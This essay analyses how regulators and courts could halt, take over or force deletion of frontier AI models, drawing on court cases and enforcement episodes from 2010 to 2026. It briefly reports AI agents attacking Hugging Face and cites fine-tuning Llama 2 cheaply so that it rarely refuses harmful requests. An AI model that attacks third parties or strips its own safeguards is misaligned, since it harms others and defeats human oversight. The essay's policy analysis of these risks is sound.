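No AI law in force provides for a receiver. In the power-grid dispute, a receiver could turn off the model without the managers' agreement, read the company's internal tests and find out who was still using the model. But an AI developer would be harder to take over than a bank.

A receiver's first problem would be keeping staff. Much of an AI researcher's pay is in shares, which a receivership might make worthless, and rivals would start making offers within hours. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had full legal authority over the company but could not run it without those employees. A receiver might need to keep only the few dozen people who understood the servers and safeguards,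 and could offer them cash. Those people would probably be enough to shut down a model safely, but not to keep developing new ones.

The receiver would also have to secure the weights before anyone could copy them. An employee who copied them would have the model itself, whereas copying a bank's loan records does not give an employee the right to collect the loans. The receiver would need engineers ready to change passwords, revoke access and find every copy, probably before most staff knew of the takeover. Cloud providers could help if the law required them to keep working for the receiver.

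Receivership of an AI developer could involve far more money than the FDIC's insurance fund holds. The fund had $153.9 billion at the end of 2025, according to GAO, whereas Anthropic alone has purchase and lease commitments of about $900 billion. A receiver could cancel many of those contracts if the law allowed it, but somebody would have to pay for staff and computing in the meantime.

Finally, AI has no equivalent of a capital ratio. Test scores for dangerous abilities depend on who runs the tests and how, and developers would dispute any threshold. A legislature could instead use an event that is easier to prove as the trigger, such as a developer's failure to obey a final stop order within 24 hours. Managers could then avoid a takeover by complying, though this trigger would not help with a model so dangerous that a day's delay was too long.

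A takeover power would also give the government control of a very capable model, which officials might want to use. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Courts have rejected compensation claims by the owners of seized banks, partly because banks accept the possibility of seizure when they join a heavily regulated industry. AI developers have not accepted this condition, though a licence could impose it. A narrower law could let a court-appointed custodian take control of only the disputed model's weights and access keys, while the managers kept running the rest of the business. The custodian would still need engineers who understood the company's systems, but far fewer staff would have a reason to leave than if the government took over the whole firm.

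## How courts enforce, delay and overturn a regulator's orders

An official who halts a model or takes over a company usually has to defend the decision before a judge. Courts are the last resort for enforcing a regulator's order, because they can jail people and have officials seize property. They also give a company its lawful way to delay an order or have it overturned.

### From a defied order to contempt

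If the regulator in the power-grid dispute ordered the developer to withdraw its model and the developer ignored the order, the government in the United States would normally sue for an injunction. If the danger is urgent, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order the same day without hearing from the developer, but the order usually lapses within 14 days. After hearing both sides, the judge can issue a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case ends.

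A judge may refuse to order a defendant to stop even if the defendant has clearly broken the law. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the US Navy had been dropping bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico during training exercises without a water pollution permit. The Supreme Court held that a judge could let the exercises continue while the Navy applied for one. Legislators can remove this discretion. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Court stopped a nearly finished dam to protect a small fish because it read the Endangered Species Act as leaving judges no choice. An AI statute could require judges to enforce a valid stop order in the same way.

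A developer that believes an injunction is unlawful must still obey it until a court lifts it. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld contempt convictions against Martin Luther King and other civil rights marchers who had disobeyed an injunction of doubtful constitutionality. The Court reasoned that they should have asked a court to lift the injunction before they marched.

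Civil contempt pressures people to obey, through fines that grow each day or jail until they comply. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, and the defendant has most of the protections of a criminal trial. The difference can decide whether a large fine is upheld. A Virginia judge fined a miners' union more than $64 million for repeatedly breaking an injunction during a strike. In 1994 the Supreme Court threw out $52 million of the fines because they were criminal in nature and the union had not had a jury trial.

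Judges also do not hold a company in contempt if there was a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the injunction forbade the company's conduct. A resisting company therefore has a reason to look for gaps in the injunction's wording.

### How Apple complied with an injunction

In September 2021 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, ruled on a lawsuit against Apple by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. Apple took up to 30 percent of purchases inside iPhone apps and barred apps from directing users to cheaper ways of paying elsewhere. The judge ordered Apple to lift the ban, but an appeals court put her order on hold, and it did not take effect until January 2024.

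Apple then allowed the links but charged 27 percent on purchases that users made within seven days of following one. Developers would also have to pay a card processor, so they would save little or nothing. Apple restricted where the links could appear and showed users a full-screen warning when they tapped one. By May 2024, only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use the links.

In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt. She found that it had deliberately designed its rules to preserve its income and that a finance executive had lied under oath. She barred Apple from charging any commission on these purchases and asked federal prosecutors to consider a criminal case. In December 2025 the appeals court upheld the contempt finding but held that a permanent ban on any commission went too far.

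The Supreme Court agreed on 30 June 2026 to hear Apple's appeal (Esfandiari, 2026, *High Court Grants Cert in Apple’s Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling*). Apple argues that a court should not punish a company for violating the "spirit" of an injunction (Law360, *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*). In November, 32 states and the District of Columbia urged the justices to uphold the contempt ruling, as did companies including Spotify and Microsoft (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*). More than five years after the injunction, the courts have not settled what Apple may charge.

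An AI developer could use the same tactic. If an injunction forbade it to offer a named model, it might retrain the model slightly and sell it under another name. A ruling for Apple would make this legally safer for the developer. Regulators would then have to list every version and form of access they wanted to stop, and go back to court whenever the developer found one they had missed.

### Whether the order stays in force during the appeal

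A company that disputes an order can obey it while it sues, or ask for a stay, which suspends the order during the case. The decision on the stay often matters more than the final judgment. Suppose an order bars the sale of a model with a commercial life of one year, and the appeal takes six months. Without a stay, the developer loses half of the model's commercial life even if it wins. A stay prevents that loss but gives the developer a reason to prolong the case.

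US courts consider four questions, which the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) sets out:

- Has the company made a "strong showing" that it is likely to win?
- Will it suffer irreparable harm without a stay?
- Would a stay harm the other side?
- Where does the public interest lie?

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, refused on 8 April to suspend the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic from defence work as a supply-chain risk, as the company had requested. The judges found the legal questions difficult and did not say who was likely to win. They accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover its losses from the government even if it won. But they decided that "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than keeping judges from managing how the military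 obtains AI during a war.

The court instead sped up the case, heard arguments on 19 May and ruled on 25 September. The Pentagon had ordered its staff on 6 March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), so the deadline passed about three weeks before the ruling.

In the EU, suing does not suspend a Commission decision. A company can ask the president of the General Court, which hears these cases first, to suspend it. The company must show that it has a plausible legal case and urgently needs protection from serious and irreparable harm. The judge then weighs the interests on both sides. Lost money rarely counts as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival, because the company can in principle claim it back later. If the Commission told a developer to withdraw a model, the developer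 would therefore probably find it harder to get the order suspended than it would in the United States.

In September 2023 the president of the EU's General Court let Amazon postpone publishing an archive of its advertisements, which the Digital Services Act requires. Six months later, a judge at the Court of Justice reversed this decision. He accepted that publication might cause Amazon serious harm, but thought that a delay of perhaps several years would do more damage to the law's purpose. Whether a court suspends an order matters less for fines, because the Commission normally lets a company provide a bank guarantee instead of paying while it appeals.

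### A drilling ban that a judge struck down

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On 28 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, halted all drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months, which stopped work on 33 exploratory wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the rigs, sued.

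On 22 June, in *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the ban. He objected that Salazar had not explained why one failed well meant that every deepwater rig was an immediate danger, or why he had set the threshold at 500 feet. Feldman did not dispute that the government could suspend dangerous drilling. Salazar's report had also implied that outside engineers supported the ban, although they had reviewed only the report's safety recommendations. Several of them protested publicly.

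An appeals court refused to suspend Feldman's ruling. On 12 July, Salazar withdrew the ban and issued another with a much longer explanation. The new ban was based on the type of safety equipment a rig used instead of the depth of the water. He had announced on the day of the ruling that a new ban was coming, so companies had little reason to restart expensive rigs in the meantime. The halt continued in practice until he lifted the second ban in October.

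Feldman held the Interior Department in contempt for replacing the first ban with another. The appeals court reversed him in 2012 because his injunction had forbidden officials to enforce the first ban and had not mentioned a replacement. In that case, the strict reading of injunctions that Apple wants protected a regulator.

A regulator that loses in court because of poor reasoning can often try again, but not if it lacks legal authority. A ban on every frontier model after one developer's accident would be vulnerable to Hornbeck's argument unless the regulator could show that the other models had the same fault.

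### Orders to delete a model

The FTC has ordered companies to destroy AI models as a remedy for misusing personal data. Everalbum, the photo app, had to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts. It also had to delete numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed from either.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters, and the system often flagged innocent customers. Under a settlement that took effect in 2024, Rite Aid may not use such systems for security for five years. It had to destroy the images it had collected and the models it had built from them, and tell outside companies that had received the images to delete them.

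Everalbum and Rite Aid had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, since outsiders cannot easily check for hidden copies. A false statement is a crime, so the FTC was relying on the companies' fear that an employee or a later investigation would expose a lie. That probably worked well enough for Everalbum, which was closing its app, and for Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain with little use for the models. A frontier developer might be more tempted to keep a copy, because its model's weights may be worth billions of dollars and would fit on a few hard drives.

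Everalbum and Rite Aid had also agreed to settle, so no court decided whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that contested it. A frontier developer would have a strong argument for a stay, because nobody can restore a deleted model if the company wins its appeal. Deletion might also destroy evidence that investigators need. A judge could instead have an independent custodian hold the weights until the case ended, although the developer would still have to swear that it had handed over every copy.

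### Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon

The dispute over the supply-chain label began with a contract. Anthropic allowed the military to use its model Claude for most purposes, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026.

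The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. He relied on two statutes that send challenges to different courts, so the company had to sue twice.

| | Case in California | Case in Washington |
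|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| During the case | Judge blocked the label on 26 March | Court refused a stay on 8 April |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Result | Label cancelled, with a permanent injunction | Label stands; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

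Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that Hegseth had punished the company for criticising the government. The only analysis behind the label was a four-page memorandum that an official wrote one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The official warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but the government offered no evidence in court that Anthropic could reach a model once the military had installed it. The day after the label became final, the same official emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

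Lin also held that the statute concerns covert sabotage, and that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a company a saboteur. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic. Lin refused to suspend her injunction even for seven days.

The Washington court reached the opposite result under the 2018 Act, which covers the risk that somebody may "manipulate" how a product works. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilful control, with or without a bad motive. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk because it restricts how the military uses its product. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception.

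The 2018 Act uses the word "manipulate" where section 3252 uses "subvert". "Manipulate" follows sabotage and malicious functions in the Act's list, which gives Henderson's view some support. But the Act also refers to "any person", which is broader than section 3252's "an adversary" and supports the majority.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own work and from contractors' work for it, but contractors can use Claude for other customers.

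### What helps an order survive

Whether a court upholds a regulator's order depends most on whether a statute clearly authorizes it. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges decide for themselves what a statute means and no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading. That makes it risky to stretch an old law to cover AI, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. By contrast, Congress passed a law in April 2024 that named TikTok and required its Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously less than nine months later, although 170 million Americans used the app. A law that survives review still depends on officials who are willing to enforce it, and President Trump declined to enforce this one for months.

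Officials should also write down their findings before they act. Judges generally assess an order by the reasons officials gave at the time and, like Lin, distrust reasons offered later. The findings can be short. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on a few paragraphs of evidence, but that evidence was specific to the aircraft and showed why the grounding was urgent.

A time limit makes an order easier to defend, because the company loses less if the regulator is wrong. It also forces officials to look at the evidence again.

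A company should get a prompt hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous surface mines immediately, partly because a mine's operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. Lin found no comparable urgency in Anthropic's case, and thought an earlier hearing would have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about how Claude works.

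A company that wins on procedure may still not get the order lifted. In a 2026 case that Lin discusses, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have let the Chinese sensor maker Hesai respond before listing it as a military company. But the court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon reconsidered.

### Constitutional arguments

A developer could claim that a stop order restricts speech, as it would with a licensing requirement. It might do better by claiming that the order was retaliation for criticising the government. It would have to show that its criticism was a substantial reason for the order, and the government would then have to prove that it would have issued the order anyway. A regulator could probably prove this if it had applied the same published test to every developer.

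The Fifth Amendment guarantees due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond before the government takes something away. It also requires compensation when the government takes private property. If the government destroyed a developer's model, the developer might claim its value, but the money would not restore it.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people have a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks to fine them for fraud. A developer would argue that the ruling also prevents an AI regulator from imposing a daily penalty itself. Congress could avoid the dispute by having the regulator ask a court to impose the penalty, though collecting it would take longer.

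### Protection from retaliation, and its cost in time

The best argument for strong judicial review is that, in Judge Lin's view, officials have already misused their power over an AI developer. Without her injunction, an order that the government later admitted had no legal basis would have forced every defence contractor to choose between Anthropic and the military. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the ruling against it leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Center for American Progress would consider letting Congress, as well as the courts, overturn a restriction on a model.

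Judges can also give a company too much protection. Thayer (2026) argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. He makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Lin reasoned that the Pentagon could buy from another supplier. A safety regulator has no such alternative, because a model's danger doesn't depend on who buys it.

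The more serious objection is that courts can be too slow. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months to decide Anthropic's case, even after expediting it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did their damage in days. If a judge had to approve every stop order first, or routinely suspended orders during appeals, the regulator might win in court only after the harm was done.

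Perez illustrates the two possible errors with an escalator. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of one in a station near Boston, and passengers walked by for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. He later died. But an escalator that stops without reason can throw people off their feet.

A statute can reduce both risks by bringing in a judge soon after an emergency order takes effect. In the power-grid dispute, the regulator might have a week to show its test results to an independent judge, who could lift the order if the evidence was poor. If the judge left it in place, the order would still lapse after a few weeks unless the regulator proved its case in full. Neither House bill provides for an independent hearing that early.

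If the regulator halted a developer by mistake for a week, the developer would lose that week's sales and could rarely recover them from the government under current law. Congress could offer compensation, which would also make officials more careful about whom they stopped. But officials who expected the government to pay for every mistake might hesitate to stop a dangerous model, and a frontier developer's sales for one week could exceed a billion dollars.

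## Leaving the country, releasing the model and being too important to stop

An order that courts uphold can still achieve little if the company has no money or staff in the country, or if other people already have copies of its model. Officials may also hesitate to enforce the order because hospitals and banks depend on the company.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a small American company, collects photos of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool that identifies people from a picture. It claims to hold more than 60 billion photos, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group. Five European authorities have fined it for breaking data protection law.

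| Country | Year of fine | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in daily penalties added in 2023 |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |

The four EU authorities' penalties total about €96 million. Clearview did not challenge them in court and had not paid them by October 2025, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). France's daily penalty of €100,000 only added to a debt the company was already ignoring. Clearview did appeal against the British fine, and that case was about to return to a lower tribunal in October 2025, more than three years after the fine.

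Regulators and campaigners then turned to Clearview's managers. Aleid Wolfsen, who chairs the Dutch authority, said it would investigate whether it could fine them for directing the violations, as PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* reports. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. A criminal case would let prosecutors use EU-wide procedures, and managers could face jail if they travelled to Europe. That might worry managers with family or business there, but those who never go could ignore it.

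American courts have had more success, because Clearview is under their jurisdiction. In 2022 the company settled a lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies in the United States. In 2025 a federal judge approved a second settlement, which gives people whose faces are in the database a claim to 23 percent of the company's value, because Clearview had too little cash to pay them.

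### 4chan and the British regulator

A regulator can collect a fine fairly easily from a company with property in the country. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) explains that the British regulator would ask a UK court to confirm the debt, then have bailiffs seize and sell the company's assets. If the company has no assets in Britain, Ofcom must find its assets or owners abroad and hope a foreign court will recognise the British judgment.

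The American message board 4chan has no staff or equipment in Britain. In October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000 for ignoring demands for information, and added daily penalties that reached their limit of £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom fined the site another £520,000, mostly for not checking users' ages. When Ofcom asked for the money again, 4chan's lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

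Other small foreign companies have refused to pay. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee, reports 31 fines against 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, and their combined £135,000 was less than 2 percent of the total. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that four of the other nine had blocked British visitors and three were carrying on as before.

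An American court would probably not help Ofcom collect its fines. 4chan sued Ofcom in Washington to stop it from enforcing the British law, but in September 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case because foreign government agencies are generally immune from such suits. The judge did not decide whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States, but he said that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and do not have to enforce foreign penalties at all (Curcio 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). The rule about penalties matters more for AI, because it could protect a developer whose case has nothing to do with free speech.

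Members of Congress want to go further with the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, which would let Americans sue foreign regulators over what the bills' supporters call censorship. Byrne (2026), 4chan's lawyer, supports this in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* and adds that 4chan has already accepted that Britain may block the site.

A frontier developer would find it much harder than 4chan to ignore Britain or the EU. The largest developers have European offices and sell to European businesses, so a court could seize their bank accounts or order customers to pay the regulator instead. Griffiths thinks larger companies are more likely to pay. But a developer planning a long fight could move its money and staff out first, as X did when it closed its Brazilian office.

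### Representatives and guarantees

Some laws require a foreign company to appoint a local representative. Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, a developer outside the EU must appoint one before putting a general-purpose model on the EU market, although most open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers the AI Office's questions. If the developer breaches its duties, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why.

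A representative gives officials somebody to write to and a copy of the documents, but little to seize. The AI Act does not make the representative pay the developer's fines, whereas the Digital Services Act lets authorities hold a platform's representative liable. A company can also refuse to appoint one. Such a refusal is easy to prove, and X's refusal in Brazil gave a judge a simple ground for blocking the platform.

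A financial guarantee would be stronger. American law requires most large ships, including foreign ones, to show, before entering US waters, that someone will pay for any oil spill. The guarantor is usually an insurer, and claimants can sue it directly. An AI law could make a foreign developer provide a bank guarantee before it sells a model. The regulator could then collect a fine without finding the developer's assets, though the developer could still decide that breaking the law was worth the fine.

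### Italy's order against ChatGPT

A company may also obey an order by leaving the market. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an emergency order that barred OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data. Eleven days earlier, ChatGPT had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for training its models on personal data.

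The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that OpenAI blocked Italian users and offered within a week to cooperate. The Garante then published its conditions for ChatGPT's return, listed in *ChatGPT*. By 30 April, OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use and ask users their age. It had longer to run an information campaign and introduce proper age checks.

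ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. OpenAI had added a form for opting out of training and a way to have inaccurate information deleted, and it applied several of its changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The Italian market was probably not OpenAI's only reason for making the changes. European regulators were setting up a joint task force on ChatGPT, so a company that stayed out of Italy might soon have faced the same demands elsewhere.

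The Garante lost its strongest means of pressure when it let ChatGPT return before OpenAI had met every condition. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to carry out the information campaign it had required. By contrast, the FAA kept each 737 MAX grounded until its owner had made the required corrections.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the EU's data protection rules, a company with a base in one member state deals mainly with that country's authority. In February 2024, nine months before the fine, the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU base. The court held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland then.

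The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations against OpenAI. The legal scholars Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), doubt that the Irish authority can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base in Ireland. If they are right, a company can escape a penalty by opening an office in the EU as well as by leaving it. They give the example of DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating. If it opened an EU office just before the first fine, the Court of Rome's reasoning would defeat every pending case. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, could still appeal to the country's highest court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

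The AI Act mostly avoids this problem for general-purpose models, because the Commission supervises them itself, wherever the developer has its office. The Rome ruling also allows national authorities to take urgent measures, such as the original order against ChatGPT.

### When leaving a market removes the danger

Leaving a country can satisfy a regulator whose law protects local users from harmful content. Ofcom investigated whether four file-sharing services did enough to combat images of child sexual abuse, and closed the cases after the services blocked British visitors (Ofcom, 2025). The block made British users less likely to see such images but did not remove the images from the services.

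While ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy, OpenAI collected no new conversations from people there, but the model had already been trained on text about Italians and kept answering questions from users in other countries. Clearview can likewise keep Europeans' faces in its database without having any European customers.

A developer's departure protects the country least when the danger can come from abroad, as in the power-grid dispute. The developer might even prefer to leave, because it would keep most of its revenue and the government would have few ways to influence it.

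A government can make access to its market depend on what a company does elsewhere. American law treats a medicine as unfit for sale if the operator of the factory where it was made refuses an inspection by the Food and Drug Administration, even if the factory is in another country. An AI law could bar a developer from the market unless it let inspectors check how it tests its models and uses them internally, anywhere in the world. This would work if the developer wanted access badly enough, which is more likely with a market as large as the EU's than with a single small country's.

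A developer can change its documents for each country more easily than it can change the model. Schwab and colleagues discuss an argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers fuller paperwork, since building the model is the expensive part. They also cite an opposing view that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so companies that sign the code would probably adopt them worldwide. For Italy, OpenAI mostly changed things around the model, such as notices, forms and settings.

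Only the country where a developer has its staff and computers can reliably stop the model from running. Schwab and colleagues describe other governments as having to regulate "models built elsewhere, by companies [they] cannot license or tax". In an emergency, these governments would have to protect their own power grids while asking Washington or Beijing to act.

### Weights that nobody can recall

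Even the developer's home government loses most of its control once other people have the weights. The US government lost control of designs for plastic guns in the same way. In May 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, to take down files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a pistol. The group obeyed, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days, and copies stayed on other websites.

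Meta lost control of its language model LLaMA in 2023. That February it began giving the model's weights to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted a link to them on 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove the copies but could not get them all taken down.

Safeguards inside a model don't solve this, because the new owner can remove them. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues retrained Meta's Llama 2 so that it rarely refused harmful requests. They used one graphics chip and spent less than $200.

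After a developer releases a model's weights, a regulator can still order websites to delete copies and cloud providers to stop running the model. These orders make casual use harder, but they do not affect anyone who has already downloaded the weights and owns suitable computers. Fines and prison terms can only deter future releases.

The powers that matter most therefore have to work before publication:

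- a licence or a compulsory waiting period for publishing the weights of a frontier model;
- testing during that period, with a power to forbid publication if the results are bad;
- security rules that make it hard for hackers or employees to copy the weights;
- an emergency order that forbids copying and publication as well as sales.

American merger law uses a waiting period for much the same reason. Courts found it very hard to separate companies that had already combined their staff and factories. Since 1976, companies planning a large merger have had to notify the government and normally wait 30 days, which gives officials time to sue before the merger happens.

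Both EU law and the FRONTIER Act normally call for a warning before officials restrict a model, which can leave time for someone to publish its weights. A company that sells access to its model has little reason to give away its main asset, but one that already planned to publish might do so sooner, and an angry employee might leak the weights. Courts face the same problem with debtors who could hide their money, and can freeze bank accounts before telling the owner. An AI law could similarly allow an immediate ban on copying and publishing the weights, followed by a hearing on whether to stop the model itself.

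Controls on publication also have drawbacks. Outside researchers learn a great deal from open weights, and small companies can build on them without depending on a large developer. Blocking one model achieves little if a foreign rival soon publishes an equally capable one. Even then, a delay of a few months could give grid operators time to repair the flaws that testers had found. A waiting period for only the most capable models would provide much of this benefit with fewer drawbacks than a general ban.

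### HSBC and the fear of stopping an essential firm

In December 2012 HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, admitted that poor controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through its American business. The US Justice Department did not prosecute. Instead HSBC paid $1.9 billion, about five weeks of its pre-tax profit that year, and accepted an outside monitor for five years.

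Prosecutors had a strong case against HSBC but feared that a conviction could lead regulators to revoke the bank's permission to operate in the United States. According to a 2016 report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, the Justice Department's money-laundering specialists recommended prosecution and senior officials overruled them. Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, had warned American officials that charges could destabilise the financial system.

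Officials also remembered Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm with about 28,000 employees in the United States that collapsed after prosecutors charged it in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction, but only after the collapse.

The fear may have been exaggerated. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff studied public companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. In 2014 two other large banks, Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas, pleaded guilty and stayed in business. Prosecutors had first checked that bank regulators would not close them in response. HSBC might also have survived a conviction if officials had prepared for one.

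### Dependence on AI developers

The June 2026 order shows that officials will sometimes stop a frontier model despite the disruption. But the public had been using Fable 5 for only three days, so not many businesses could have come to rely on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for two years would have been a much harder decision.

Governments depend on developers too. Even after labelling Anthropic a security risk, the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove the company's products. If a safety regulator had wanted them switched off immediately, the military would probably have objected.

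The risk of US trade retaliation gives European officials another reason to hesitate. In September 2025 the Commission reportedly postponed a fine against Google after its trade commissioner objected. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine days later, and President Trump threatened trade measures in response. That December, after the Commission fined X, the US government imposed entry bans on four European campaigners and Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

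The Commission still fined both companies, so American pressure does not always succeed. But its effect is hard to measure because outsiders cannot count the cases that officials decided not to open.

### Preparing to stop a model that people rely on

Regulators are more likely to use a power that does not shut down the whole company. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it had corrected its management failures. Customers kept their accounts, and the limit stayed in place for seven years. A regulator could similarly stop a developer from accepting new customers, or restrict a model to hospitals and other organisations the regulator had checked.

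In the power-grid dispute, a limit on growth would not stop existing customers from misusing the model. Blocking requests about hacking would target the misuse more directly, provided the developer's filters worked. The shutdown duties in the AI Kill Switch Act would make such partial limits easier to impose.

Customers can also prepare to manage without a model. Perez proposes fallback systems that do not depend on AI, for when an attempt to stop an AI system fails. They would also reduce the harm from a successful stop. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to have plans for leaving technology suppliers that support their critical functions. A hospital could keep a second developer's model ready, but that would not help if a regulator had to halt both models because they shared a fault. For the most urgent tasks, the hospital would need staff who could still do the work themselves.

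An accident in July 2024 suggests that preparation helps companies recover faster from an outage. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled roughly 7,000 flights over five days, while other large American airlines recovered much sooner. But the airlines used different systems, so preparation may explain only part of the difference in recovery time.

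Large banks must also write plans for their own failure, known as living wills, which regulators can reject. An AI developer's plan could list the customers who would be in danger without its models, explain how to move them to another supplier, and set the order for switching off services. Living wills have a mixed record. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, Swiss officials had a plan for winding it down, but they arranged a sale to UBS instead because they feared that using the plan would cause a wider panic.

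Officials might trust a shutdown plan more if they had seen it work. A regulator could require developers to switch off a widely used model for an hour on a date announced in advance, starting with customers for whom an interruption would be safe. Customers that could not cope without the model would then have time to arrange a substitute before an emergency.
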